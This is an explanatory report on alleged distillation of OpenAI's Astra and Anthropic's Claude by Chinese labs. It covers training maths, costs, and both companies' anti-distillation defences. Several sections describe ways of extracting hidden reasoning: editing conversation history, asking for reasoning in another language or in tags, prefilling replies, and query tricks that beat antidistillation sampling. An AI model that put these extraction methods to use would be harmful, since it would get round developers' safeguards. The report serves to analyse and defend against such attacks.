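These accounts are not evidence for or against the claim that the labs trained on Astra's outputs. A developer can use both reinforcement learning and distillation on the same model. Companies seldom list their post-training data in a launch announcement, so the omission would be normal whether or not some of that data came from Astra.

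### What the gains can tell us

DeepSeek had made an even bigger jump than October's before Astra was on sale. On 31 July it updated V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, and the model's score on DeepSWE rose to 54.4 from the preview version's 7.3, according to a table published by NVIDIA. Its score on an older version of Terminal-Bench rose from 61.8 to 82.7. The DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* attributes the improvement to a fresh round of fine-tuning on an unchanged architecture, which is also what happened in October. We would expect rapid improvement soon after Astra's release if the labs had distilled it, but the July update shows that the October gains didn't require Astra. It doesn't show that DeepSeek works without distillation, because the company could have distilled some other American model in July.

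The areas where a model improved are more informative than how quickly it improved. Astra was especially strong in mathematics and science, but K3.1 Pro improved very little there. It gained two points each on CritPt and SciCode, and finished 30 points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench Science. This is evidence against Moonshot having copied Astra's abilities broadly, but much weaker evidence against narrower distillation, because Moonshot could have sent Astra only programming and office tasks.

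K3.1 Pro's scores don't look particularly like Astra's either, and on their own they give no reason to single out Astra as the teacher. Franzen lists Moonshot's figures on six tests for K3.1 Pro, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and K3.1 Pro is closer to Opus than to Astra on five. However, six tests are too few to identify a teacher, and models of similar overall ability often get similar scores.

K3.1 Pro also beat Astra on several tests, including the Intelligence Index. A model that only imitates a teacher will usually do somewhat worse than the teacher, so imitating Astra can't fully explain K3.1 Pro's results. Moonshot may have used several teachers, each for what it did best. Or it may have first trained K3 on Astra's answers and then improved on them through reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning produced most of the gains, as Moonshot says. The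 gains are largest in programming and software use, where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

Long tasks with strict tests magnify small improvements, so the jump from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench could reflect about three months of ordinary progress, even though the score on Moonshot's internal programming test rose by only five points. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete about 67%. Moonshot could have achieved that improvement by having the model practise on many similar tasks, or by training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, and the score would look the same either way.

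DeepSeek's results fit distillation a little better. 1017 moved towards Astra's score on Terminal-Bench but remained below it, as a student model normally would. Its gain on Humanity's Last Exam also has no obvious connection with the one training method DeepSeek described, since practice at building games and 3D scenes shouldn't teach a model much about academic subjects. DeepSeek must have done something else too. That could have been training on Astra's answers to academic questions, but it could equally have been reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, or a better selection of textbooks and papers.

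The shorter outputs are similarly ambiguous. A student model trained on concise solutions will write more concisely, but a developer can get the same effect by rewarding correct answers more when they use fewer tokens.

### Where the models stood in December 2026

K3.1 Pro remained one of the strongest open-weight models, but American companies had moved further ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, it put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's open-weight model Ergo. Astra had come out 50 days before K3.1 Pro and 62 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so K3.1 Pro must have caught up with a proprietary model older than Astra.

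The gap in scores had grown since October. At its launch, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By then OpenAI had replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

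## How does training on another model's outputs work, and what does it save?

Distillation began as a way to shrink a company's own models. A developer with full access to a large model and a small one trained the small one to match the large one's output probabilities. Someone who reaches a rival's model through an API usually gets only text, so distilling a model like Astra usually means the simpler method of training on that text, which carries less information per example than the probabilities do.

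### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. They wanted to replace a large network, or a group of networks whose predictions they averaged, with one that needed little enough computation to serve many users. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information that the correct label doesn't. For example, a network that recognises pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot.

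The same is true of words. Suppose a language model has to continue "The soup is too" and can choose only "hot", "salty" or "purple". It first gives each word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Here *v* is a word's score and *T* is the temperature, normally 1. If the teacher's scores for "hot", "salty" and "purple" are 6, 3 and 0, their probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order is the same, but the unlikely words now have enough weight to influence the student.

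The student's training minimises this loss, where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's at the same temperature:

$$L = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Suppose the student starts with scores of 3 for "hot", 0 for "salty" and 3 for "purple". At a temperature of 3, its probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42%. Without the factor *T*², the loss is 1.11, and its minimum is 0.83, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The first adjustment raises the student's scores for "hot" and "salty" and lowers its score for "purple". Training on the single word "hot" would have lowered the score for "salty" as well.

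A high temperature shrinks the adjustments, and the factor *T*² makes up for that. The factor matters when the developer also trains the student on known correct answers, because otherwise the balance between the two goals would change with the temperature. After training, the developer sets the student's temperature back to 1.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

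### Learning from text alone

An API customer can't normally repeat that experiment. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs don't expose the information the original method needs, and suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for what labs do today. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple version, in which the student trains on prompts paired with the teacher's replies.

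This version also predates chatbots. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used it for machine translation. In theory, the student should match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, so no computer could add them all up. Kim and Rush had the teacher search for a highly probable translation of each sentence and trained the student on that one. *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) sets out the simplification, which leaves this loss:

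$$L = -\log q(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The prompt is *x*, and *y* is the teacher's reply, taken one token at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.21. Most of the loss comes from the third token, so training changes the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability. Developers use the same loss in pre-training, so a lab needs only the teacher's text and no special software.

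The teacher's text still reflects its probabilities, but each reply carries only a little information about them. Over thousands of replies to the soup prompt, the teacher would write "salty" about one time in 21 and "purple" about one time in 420. To measure those rates, a customer would have to buy many replies to the same prompt, and it usually makes more sense to buy answers to different questions.

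### From prompts to a trained model

Distillation can contribute to every phase of training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A lab could add a teacher's text to its pre-training data. In post-training, the lab first chooses prompts. It looks for questions that the teacher answers correctly and the student does not, because questions the student already gets right teach it little and questions the teacher gets wrong waste money. The lab also chooses which skills to target. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges concentrated on reasoning and tool use by agents, programming, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images.

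The lab then collects the replies. One reply may be enough for a mathematics problem, but agent work requires a record of the whole job: the task, the teacher's first command, the computer's response, the next command, and so on until the program works or the agent stops. The lab normally trains the student only on the teacher's part of the record, because the student doesn't need to learn to reproduce the computer's responses.

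Next the lab throws out bad examples, which it can find by running programs against tests or comparing results with known answers. This filter can make the training set better than the teacher's unfiltered output. If the teacher repairs a faulty program in six attempts out of ten, the lab can train the student on only those six. Essays and business advice are harder to filter because no test can settle whether they are good, so a lab may use another model to judge them.

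Supervised training follows, using the text loss above. DeepSeek published an early large example in January 2025, with its own R1 as the teacher. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek generated about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. The students ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on them.

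A lab can also use the teacher as a grader during reinforcement learning. For example, the student might write eight versions of a financial report. The teacher scores each one on whether the figures add up, whether the report answers the client's question, and whether it mentions the main risks. Training then makes the student more likely to write reports like the high-scoring ones. The student learns the teacher's standards without imitating its prose. At Astra's list price, grading a 2,000-token report with a 200-token verdict would cost about three cents if the grader used no hidden reasoning.

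Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading, as part of a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges. Interconnects considers it very unlikely that Claude was grading a live training run, because DeepSeek's access was so widely distributed. It also considers the total volume too small to have had much effect on DeepSeek's next model. A lab could still use a modest number of grades to train its own grading model, then run that model as often as it liked.

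### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A final answer gives the student model very little to learn from. Training it on a hard mathematics problem followed by "417" makes "417" more likely after that problem, but doesn't help it solve the next one. A reasoning trace gives hundreds of small steps between the question and the answer, and each step is easier to predict from those before it. The trace also shows how the teacher model recovers from mistakes, for example by checking why two results disagree. A tidied-up answer leaves out these corrections, which the student will often need to make when it works alone.

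A summary falls somewhere in between. It may include the teacher's switch from substitution to a proof by contradiction but leave out why the substitution failed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company trained a pre-trained Claude model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated the training with summaries of that reasoning instead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the student trained on full reasoning solved 402 (80.4%) and the student trained on summaries solved 359 (71.8%). The first student therefore failed on about 30% fewer problems. Chance differences in which problems a student happens to solve would rarely produce a gap that large, though two training runs with the same data can also differ somewhat.

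The gap measures the advantage of training on full reasoning over training on summaries. Measuring the total benefit of distillation would require a comparison with the same student trained without any of Opus's outputs. The student trained on summaries still solved more than two thirds of the problems, but without that comparison it's unclear how much of this came from the summaries and how much from the student's own pre-training. The teacher and student also came from the same company, and a model with a different pre-training history might gain more or less from Opus's reasoning.

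OpenAI described a similar result in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from an experiment on programming and defensive security work. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students given exact traces did better than students given high-level summaries, after a small amount of reinforcement learning as well as supervised training. The reinforcement learning matters because it might have let the second group catch up by working out the missing steps. Both companies have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, and both experiments support hiding it. Still, the result is what we would expect from how the training works, and two competitors found it separately.

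OpenAI hides Astra's full reasoning traces, so much of the text that a lab would most like to train on isn't for sale. This matters less for agent records than for mathematics answers, because the sequence of commands shows much of the method even without the reasoning between them.

### What the data costs

OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Customers also pay for hidden reasoning, so a reply with 2,000 visible tokens may cost much more than its length suggests. For its estimate of the Claude campaigns, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses that range for Astra's output, including hidden reasoning, and adds 2,000 tokens of input. Three rows use the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each Chinese lab in February, to show what campaigns of that size would cost with Astra.

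| Number of exchanges | Cost at 10,000 output tokens each | Cost at 25,000 output tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek's with Claude) | $78,000 | $190,000 |
| 1 million | $520,000 | $1.3 million |
| 3.4 million (Moonshot's with Claude) | $1.8 million | $4.3 million |
| 13 million (MiniMax's with Claude) | $6.8 million | $16.5 million |

These are list prices, and a lab that buys through a reseller may pay more or less. OpenAI charged half the list price for batch requests, which suit customers who can wait for the replies. If a lab discards a quarter of the replies as wrong, it pays a third more for each one it keeps.

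Costs add up differently for agent records, because the agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, the record grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, and Astra writes 20,000 of them. Rereading costs about $2.50 at the reduced rate for stored input, storing the text costs $1.25, and the output costs $1, for a total of $4.75. A hundred thousand such jobs would cost $475,000, and OpenAI would record them as five million exchanges. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab has learned, because the same count could come from five million short questions, which are a very different training set from 100,000 long jobs.

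Training a frontier model instead can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. It uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive runs at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch's own *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimates the cost of a training run from the wear on the chips and the electricity used, and finds that this cost grew 2.4-fold a year across 45 leading models.

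A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Denain and Wu's standard chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If it runs at 25% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million. Across the full range of their assumptions, the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million.

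Astra was probably more expensive. According to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, said the company used more than 100,000 chips to pre-train it at the Stargate data centre in Texas. OpenAI hasn't said how long this took. Renting 100,000 chips for ninety days at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $650 million, and the newest chips may well cost more than $3 an hour.

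So a million exchanges, at $520,000, would cost less than a thousandth of this estimate for Astra's pre-training. But the comparison exaggerates the saving, because a lab that buys Astra's answers still has to pre-train its own model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek had both done.

A fairer comparison is with other ways to get the same post-training data. If human experts charged $50 an hour and spent an hour on each solution, a million solutions would cost $50 million, about 100 times as much as a million from Astra. A lab can also generate solutions with its own model and keep the correct ones. Each attempt costs little, but this produces no solutions to problems the model never solves, which are the problems where a stronger teacher is most useful.

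Distillation may also save a lab many experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that can see what works doesn't need to repeat all of this work, and training on a leader's outputs is one way to benefit from the leader's experiments.

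If followers do save in this way, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending, but the evidence for this is thin. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Z.ai's share is only slightly above OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, although Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. They consider the results inconclusive, and followers can learn from published papers and rumours as well as from another model's outputs.

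### What a student still needs

Besides the replies, the developer must pay for the computing power to train the student. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on how much computing power is available for training. For supervised training, the computing bill is small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters when generating text, so a model of that size would need about 10²¹ operations to train on ten billion tokens. At the prices above, one pass through the data would cost roughly $2,000. The true cost could be several times higher, because large mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently, but it would still be very small.

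Reinforcement learning requires much more computing, and the student model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing and that another model's outputs can't replace them. A lab can pay for Astra to grade the attempts, but it needs its own chips to generate them.

The same difference explains a weakness of pure imitation. During supervised training, the student always continues from text that the teacher wrote. When it works alone, it continues from its own text, including its own mistakes. A student trained only on successful repairs may not be able to recover after it deletes the wrong file. Full traces help because they contain some mistakes, but these are the teacher's, and a weaker model makes others.

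Pre-training limits what a student can learn too. Even a million replies contain only a tiny fraction of the text that a model reads in pre-training. They can teach a method that applies to many problems, such as running the tests before changing the code, but not most of what the teacher knows about minor rivers or obscure programming libraries, because the lab would have to ask about each one. Hinton's student could learn about 3s without seeing any because it received the teacher's probabilities for every digit. A student that gets only text misses most of that indirect information. Training a student on facts it doesn't already know may also encourage it to guess, because it learns to state details confidently without knowing them.

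A weak pre-trained model can still improve, because post-training can evidently add a great deal without better pre-training. In Kaplan's figures, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same pre-training performance but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Anthropic didn't test all the models under the same settings, so small differences mean little. Radar Digital credits the gains in these cases to reinforcement learning, which a lab can't get from a teacher model.

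Training on another model's text can also make a student worse. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen this happen unexpectedly, and that fitting a teacher's outputs into an existing training process is a research problem. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to find the cause ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, and "off-model" means that the text came from a different model). The experimenters trained a student on an even mixture of two kinds of example, labelled "mode A" and "mode B", and tested it under each label. Its performance fell only in mode B. They concluded that the student had kept its general ability to reason, but had picked up shallow habits that suited the mode B examples and used them only in that mode.

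If that explanation holds for large commercial models, the damage should be repairable, because the student still has the underlying ability. A lab might mix the student's own successful answers into the training data, or follow the supervised training with reinforcement learning. But either remedy requires testing, and a lab that switches to a new teacher has to find out again which of the teacher's outputs help.

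A student model can still outperform its teacher. Interconnects gives the example of Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model that for a time outperformed the larger Opus line, and attributes much of this to how well Anthropic distilled it from Opus. Anthropic could see the teacher's full reasoning and query it without limit, which a lab buying replies through an API cannot do.

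## Why did Chinese labs reportedly turn from Claude to GPT-6 Astra?

The reported move from Claude to Astra has two likely explanations. Anthropic's new limits on extracting Claude's reasoning cover API accounts opened after 31 August 2026, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It isn't certain that the labs gave up Claude, because a developer can distill several models at once, and OpenAI had accused Chinese labs of distilling its models long before Astra.

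### Anthropic's accusations from February to September

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax made over 13 million and DeepSeek made less than 1%. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to its lab with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users.

Anthropic used the request data to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, whose accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several kinds, and their data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. A match with a named employee is much better evidence than a shared internet address, which unrelated customers of one reseller might also share.

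All three labs wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such topics.

DeepSeek and Moonshot were already trying to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a plausible reconstruction of Claude's actual reasoning, so it probably omits most of the false starts, but it still gives a student model steps to learn from. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

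Anthropic's post includes no reply from any of the three labs. Interconnects' objection that DeepSeek made too few exchanges to matter much applies less strongly to MiniMax, which made more than 80 times as many.

In its next accusation, in June, Anthropic tied 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts Anthropic's September figure for Alibaba at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total for three labs. The June and September figures may overlap, so we shouldn't add them.

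The Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. That is roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. The accounts in the February campaigns had averaged about 670 exchanges each in total. Agents could produce such heavy traffic, since one job may take 50 requests. At that rate, the 151 million exchanges would represent only about three million jobs.

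The Alibaba figure comes from Anthropic's threat report of 10 September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, names five of the seven labs: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Alibaba's campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Across the campaigns, the labs again wanted agent skills and programming, as well as data analysis and logical reasoning.

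According to ClawBeat, the labs avoided the expense of writing millions of useful prompts by feeding Claude conversations between users and the labs' own models. They also passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and bought user transcripts from resellers. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't have to contact Anthropic, so Anthropic would find it harder to trace.

Most of this activity involved Anthropic's less powerful models. Only one case in the September report, a distillation case, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case may or may not be the one the White House meant when it accused Moonshot of distilling Fable for K3. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they aren't a representative sample. Still, they suggest that for much of 2026 the labs were learning mainly from Claude Opus and smaller models, and Astra would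 have been a clear step up.

Moonshot and China's commerce ministry had rejected similar accusations in July, but those statements were about K3 and came before the September report.

Claude may also look like a more popular target than it was, because Anthropic has published unusually detailed counts. If the OpenAI accusation that Ruberry reported is also right, Moonshot was using OpenAI's models in July, before Anthropic's new limits and before Astra was public.

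### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic was already hiding Claude's full reasoning before the autumn. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier measures against distillation. Anthropic gave customers summaries of Claude 4's reasoning. From Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, it stopped letting customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, a technique that can help steer a model into revealing more. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company could also insert invented tools into the model's instructions, presumably to spoil any training data that a distiller collected.

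A summary protects the reasoning only if customers can't get the original some other way. The defences Anthropic described on 12 October mostly block those other ways. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail.

The first change prevents accounts opened after 31 August from editing the conversation history when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. A program that uses Claude through the API resends the earlier conversation with each request, and this can include protected reasoning that Claude can read but the customer can't. A distiller could edit the history to try to make Claude repeat the reasoning in plain text, and a reseller with thousands of accounts could try thousands of variations. The rule should become more effective over time, because when Anthropic bans a fraudulent account, any new account that replaces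 it is subject to the rule.

Anthropic also restricted which models and organisations can use protected reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so a distiller can't ask a model with weaker defences to copy it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning, which stops a network of accounts from sharing it.

Two-stage classifiers, programs that look for suspicious requests, block further extraction attempts. According to 许, they have caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. Anthropic says the classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That rate doesn't measure how many extraction attempts get through, since a classifier that never blocked anything would have a false-positive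 rate of zero.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged them for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so repeated attempts to get past those safeguards cost money even when they fail.

The measures also affect honest developers. Some had to rewrite software that edited the conversation history, and customers still pay for requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. Even a small error rate adds up when an agent makes many requests per job. If the classifiers wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5% of 50-request jobs would have at least one request blocked.

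许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $4 million to $20 million, or less with discounts for cached input. A company that does nothing to stop distillers keeps this money and avoids the cost of building defences, as Anthropic pointed out.

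### What the claimed reduction measures

Anthropic cited "early evidence" that the new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying the number was now "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

For a campaign as large as Alibaba's, if the amount of reasoning collected fell in proportion, a 90% cut would leave the reasoning from 15 million exchanges and a 99% cut would leave it from 1.5 million. Even 1.5 million is ten times DeepSeek's total in the February accusation.

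The figure also leaves out final answers and the commands an agent gives, which a distiller can still collect and train on. Full reasoning is more useful for training, but in Anthropic's own experiment a student model trained on summaries did nearly as well. So a 95% cut in the reasoning collected could reduce what a Chinese model learns from Claude by much less than 95%.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillers used to extract 110 units of reasoning and Anthropic detected 100. If they now extract 35 and Anthropic detects 5, the measured fall is 95% but the real fall is 68%. New defences make such an overestimate more likely because they give distillers a reason to hide better.

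The defences may not explain all of the fall. Alibaba's traffic averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day from May to July and peaked at nearly twice that, so a comparison with a busy week would show a larger drop than a comparison with an ordinary one. The labs may also have sent fewer requests to Claude in September because they preferred Astra. In that case, the move to Astra would partly explain Anthropic's good result, even if the defences had also contributed to the move.

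Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich give a more general reason for caution. They argue that a defence against distillation has no fixed success rate, because the result depends on what the tester assumes an attacker can do. They describe an attacker by how many requests it can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use.

They demonstrated this with antidistillation sampling, a defence that biases a teacher model towards words likely to harm any student model trained on them. The student was a small Llama model, and its training data came from 5,231 school mathematics problems. In the original test, the attacker asked each question once and trained the student on every answer. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

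The researchers first deleted repeated passages from the teacher's answers. This alone recovered much of the lost accuracy and required no extra requests. They then allowed themselves twice as many requests as problems, and used the extra ones to ask again when an answer was wrong. At the defence's three mildest settings, the student did almost as well as it would have with no defence. Finally, they made every reply begin with "First", which added about five percentage points. With enough requests, this almost completely cancelled the defence at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

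Anthropic's defences work differently from those in this experiment, and Anthropic has removed the feature that made the last attack possible, so the experiment doesn't show that its defences fail. Anthropic's figure also has an advantage over a laboratory test because it is based on real distillers with a strong incentive to succeed. But those distillers had at most six weeks to adapt before Anthropic reported the result. The reduction may shrink as they find new methods, or grow as Anthropic bans their older accounts.

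Summaries don't fully protect a model either. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models could recover a meaningful amount of ability from summarised reasoning, even when the distiller trained on every example instead of selecting the best ones. A more careful distiller would give extra weight to the examples that taught the student most, and Libon and colleagues report that this made other defences considerably less effective.

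### Did the defences or the new model cause the move?

| Date in 2026 | Claude | OpenAI's models | DeepSeek and Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | – | – |
| July | Last month of the reported Alibaba campaign | Activity that OpenAI later links to Moonshot | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 31 August | Accounts opened after this date can't edit Claude's history | – | – |
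| 3 September | – | OpenAI releases Astra | – |
| 10 September | Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs | – | DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash |
| 24 September | Anthropic starts charging for blocked requests again | – | – |
| 30 September | – | OpenAI accuses people linked to Moonshot | – |
| 12 October | Anthropic reports the 90 to 99% cut | – | – |
| 17 October | – | – | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash 1017 |
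| 23 October | – | – | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 28 October | – | The Information reports heavy use of Astra | – |

The dates fit the idea that Anthropic's defences pushed the labs away. IBTimes UK places the reported use of Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, but does not say that the safeguards caused the switch. In its October post, according to 许, Anthropic urged other companies to build similar defences because attackers could otherwise turn to less protected models. Anthropic published the post 16 days before The Information's report, so it was not explaining news that was already out. It did have a commercial interest in its competitors taking on the same costs.

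One difficulty with this explanation is that Anthropic's defences mainly protect reasoning, and OpenAI also hides Astra's full reasoning. A lab that wanted reasoning would gain by switching only if it was easier to extract from Astra. It may have been, since OpenAI reported in November that it had reduced leaks of its models' reasoning, which suggests there were leaks in September and October. A lab that wanted only answers and agent records had less reason to leave Claude, unless Anthropic kept banning its accounts.

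Alternatively, the labs may simply have wanted the new model. The best evidence for this comes from MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. No new defence had forced it to move. DeepSeek and Moonshot could have responded to Astra in the same way. The Information also describes strong general demand for Astra, with Chinese labs as only one group of customers.

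But Astra had no overall lead over Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later in September. Moonshot also doesn't seem to have wanted Astra for its strength in science, since K3.1 Pro improved very little there. Astra's appeal is easier to understand if the labs had mostly been limited to older Opus models. They could also have wanted a second teacher model with different strengths, and would then have had no need to stop using Claude.

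Price is a poor explanation, because Astra's list price was two and a half times that of Opus 5.5. Claude could still have been more expensive per useful reply if labs were charged for blocked requests. If a blocked request cost as much as a successful one and both models used the same number of tokens, this would happen once Anthropic blocked more than 60% of a lab's requests. A lab trying to extract reasoning could well have that many blocked, but one collecting ordinary answers would not. List prices also matter less to resellers who use stolen credit cards.

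It's unclear whether Astra was easier to reach than Claude, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves China. Switching would have been simple, though, because the proxy services that Anthropic described sell access to several companies' models. A lab that already bought Claude through one of them might have needed only to request a different model. This could explain how the labs switched so quickly, but not why they wanted to. They reportedly switched again later, to Google's Gemini.

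The sources give somewhat more support to the view that Anthropic's defences drove the labs away, with Astra's release giving them a good alternative. Anthropic could use its records to test this. If the defences were the main cause, traffic from DeepSeek and Moonshot should have fallen most on the accounts that could no longer edit Claude's history. If the labs simply preferred Astra, traffic should have fallen about equally on older accounts, which could still edit it, and the fall should have begun only after 3 September.

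## What has OpenAI done about it, and what happened after the report?

Before Astra went on sale, OpenAI had stopped one campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It disclosed that campaign on 30 September 2026 and tightened its systems. In November it reported further progress against leaks. By early December, Chinese developers were reportedly turning to Google's Gemini instead.

### The July campaign

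The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest known activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (CyberScoop), reports that the volume rose gradually until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching the same extraction pattern, from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation.

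OpenAI says the operators misused the ordinary access that any customer has. Despite the article's headline, the company says they did not break its encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

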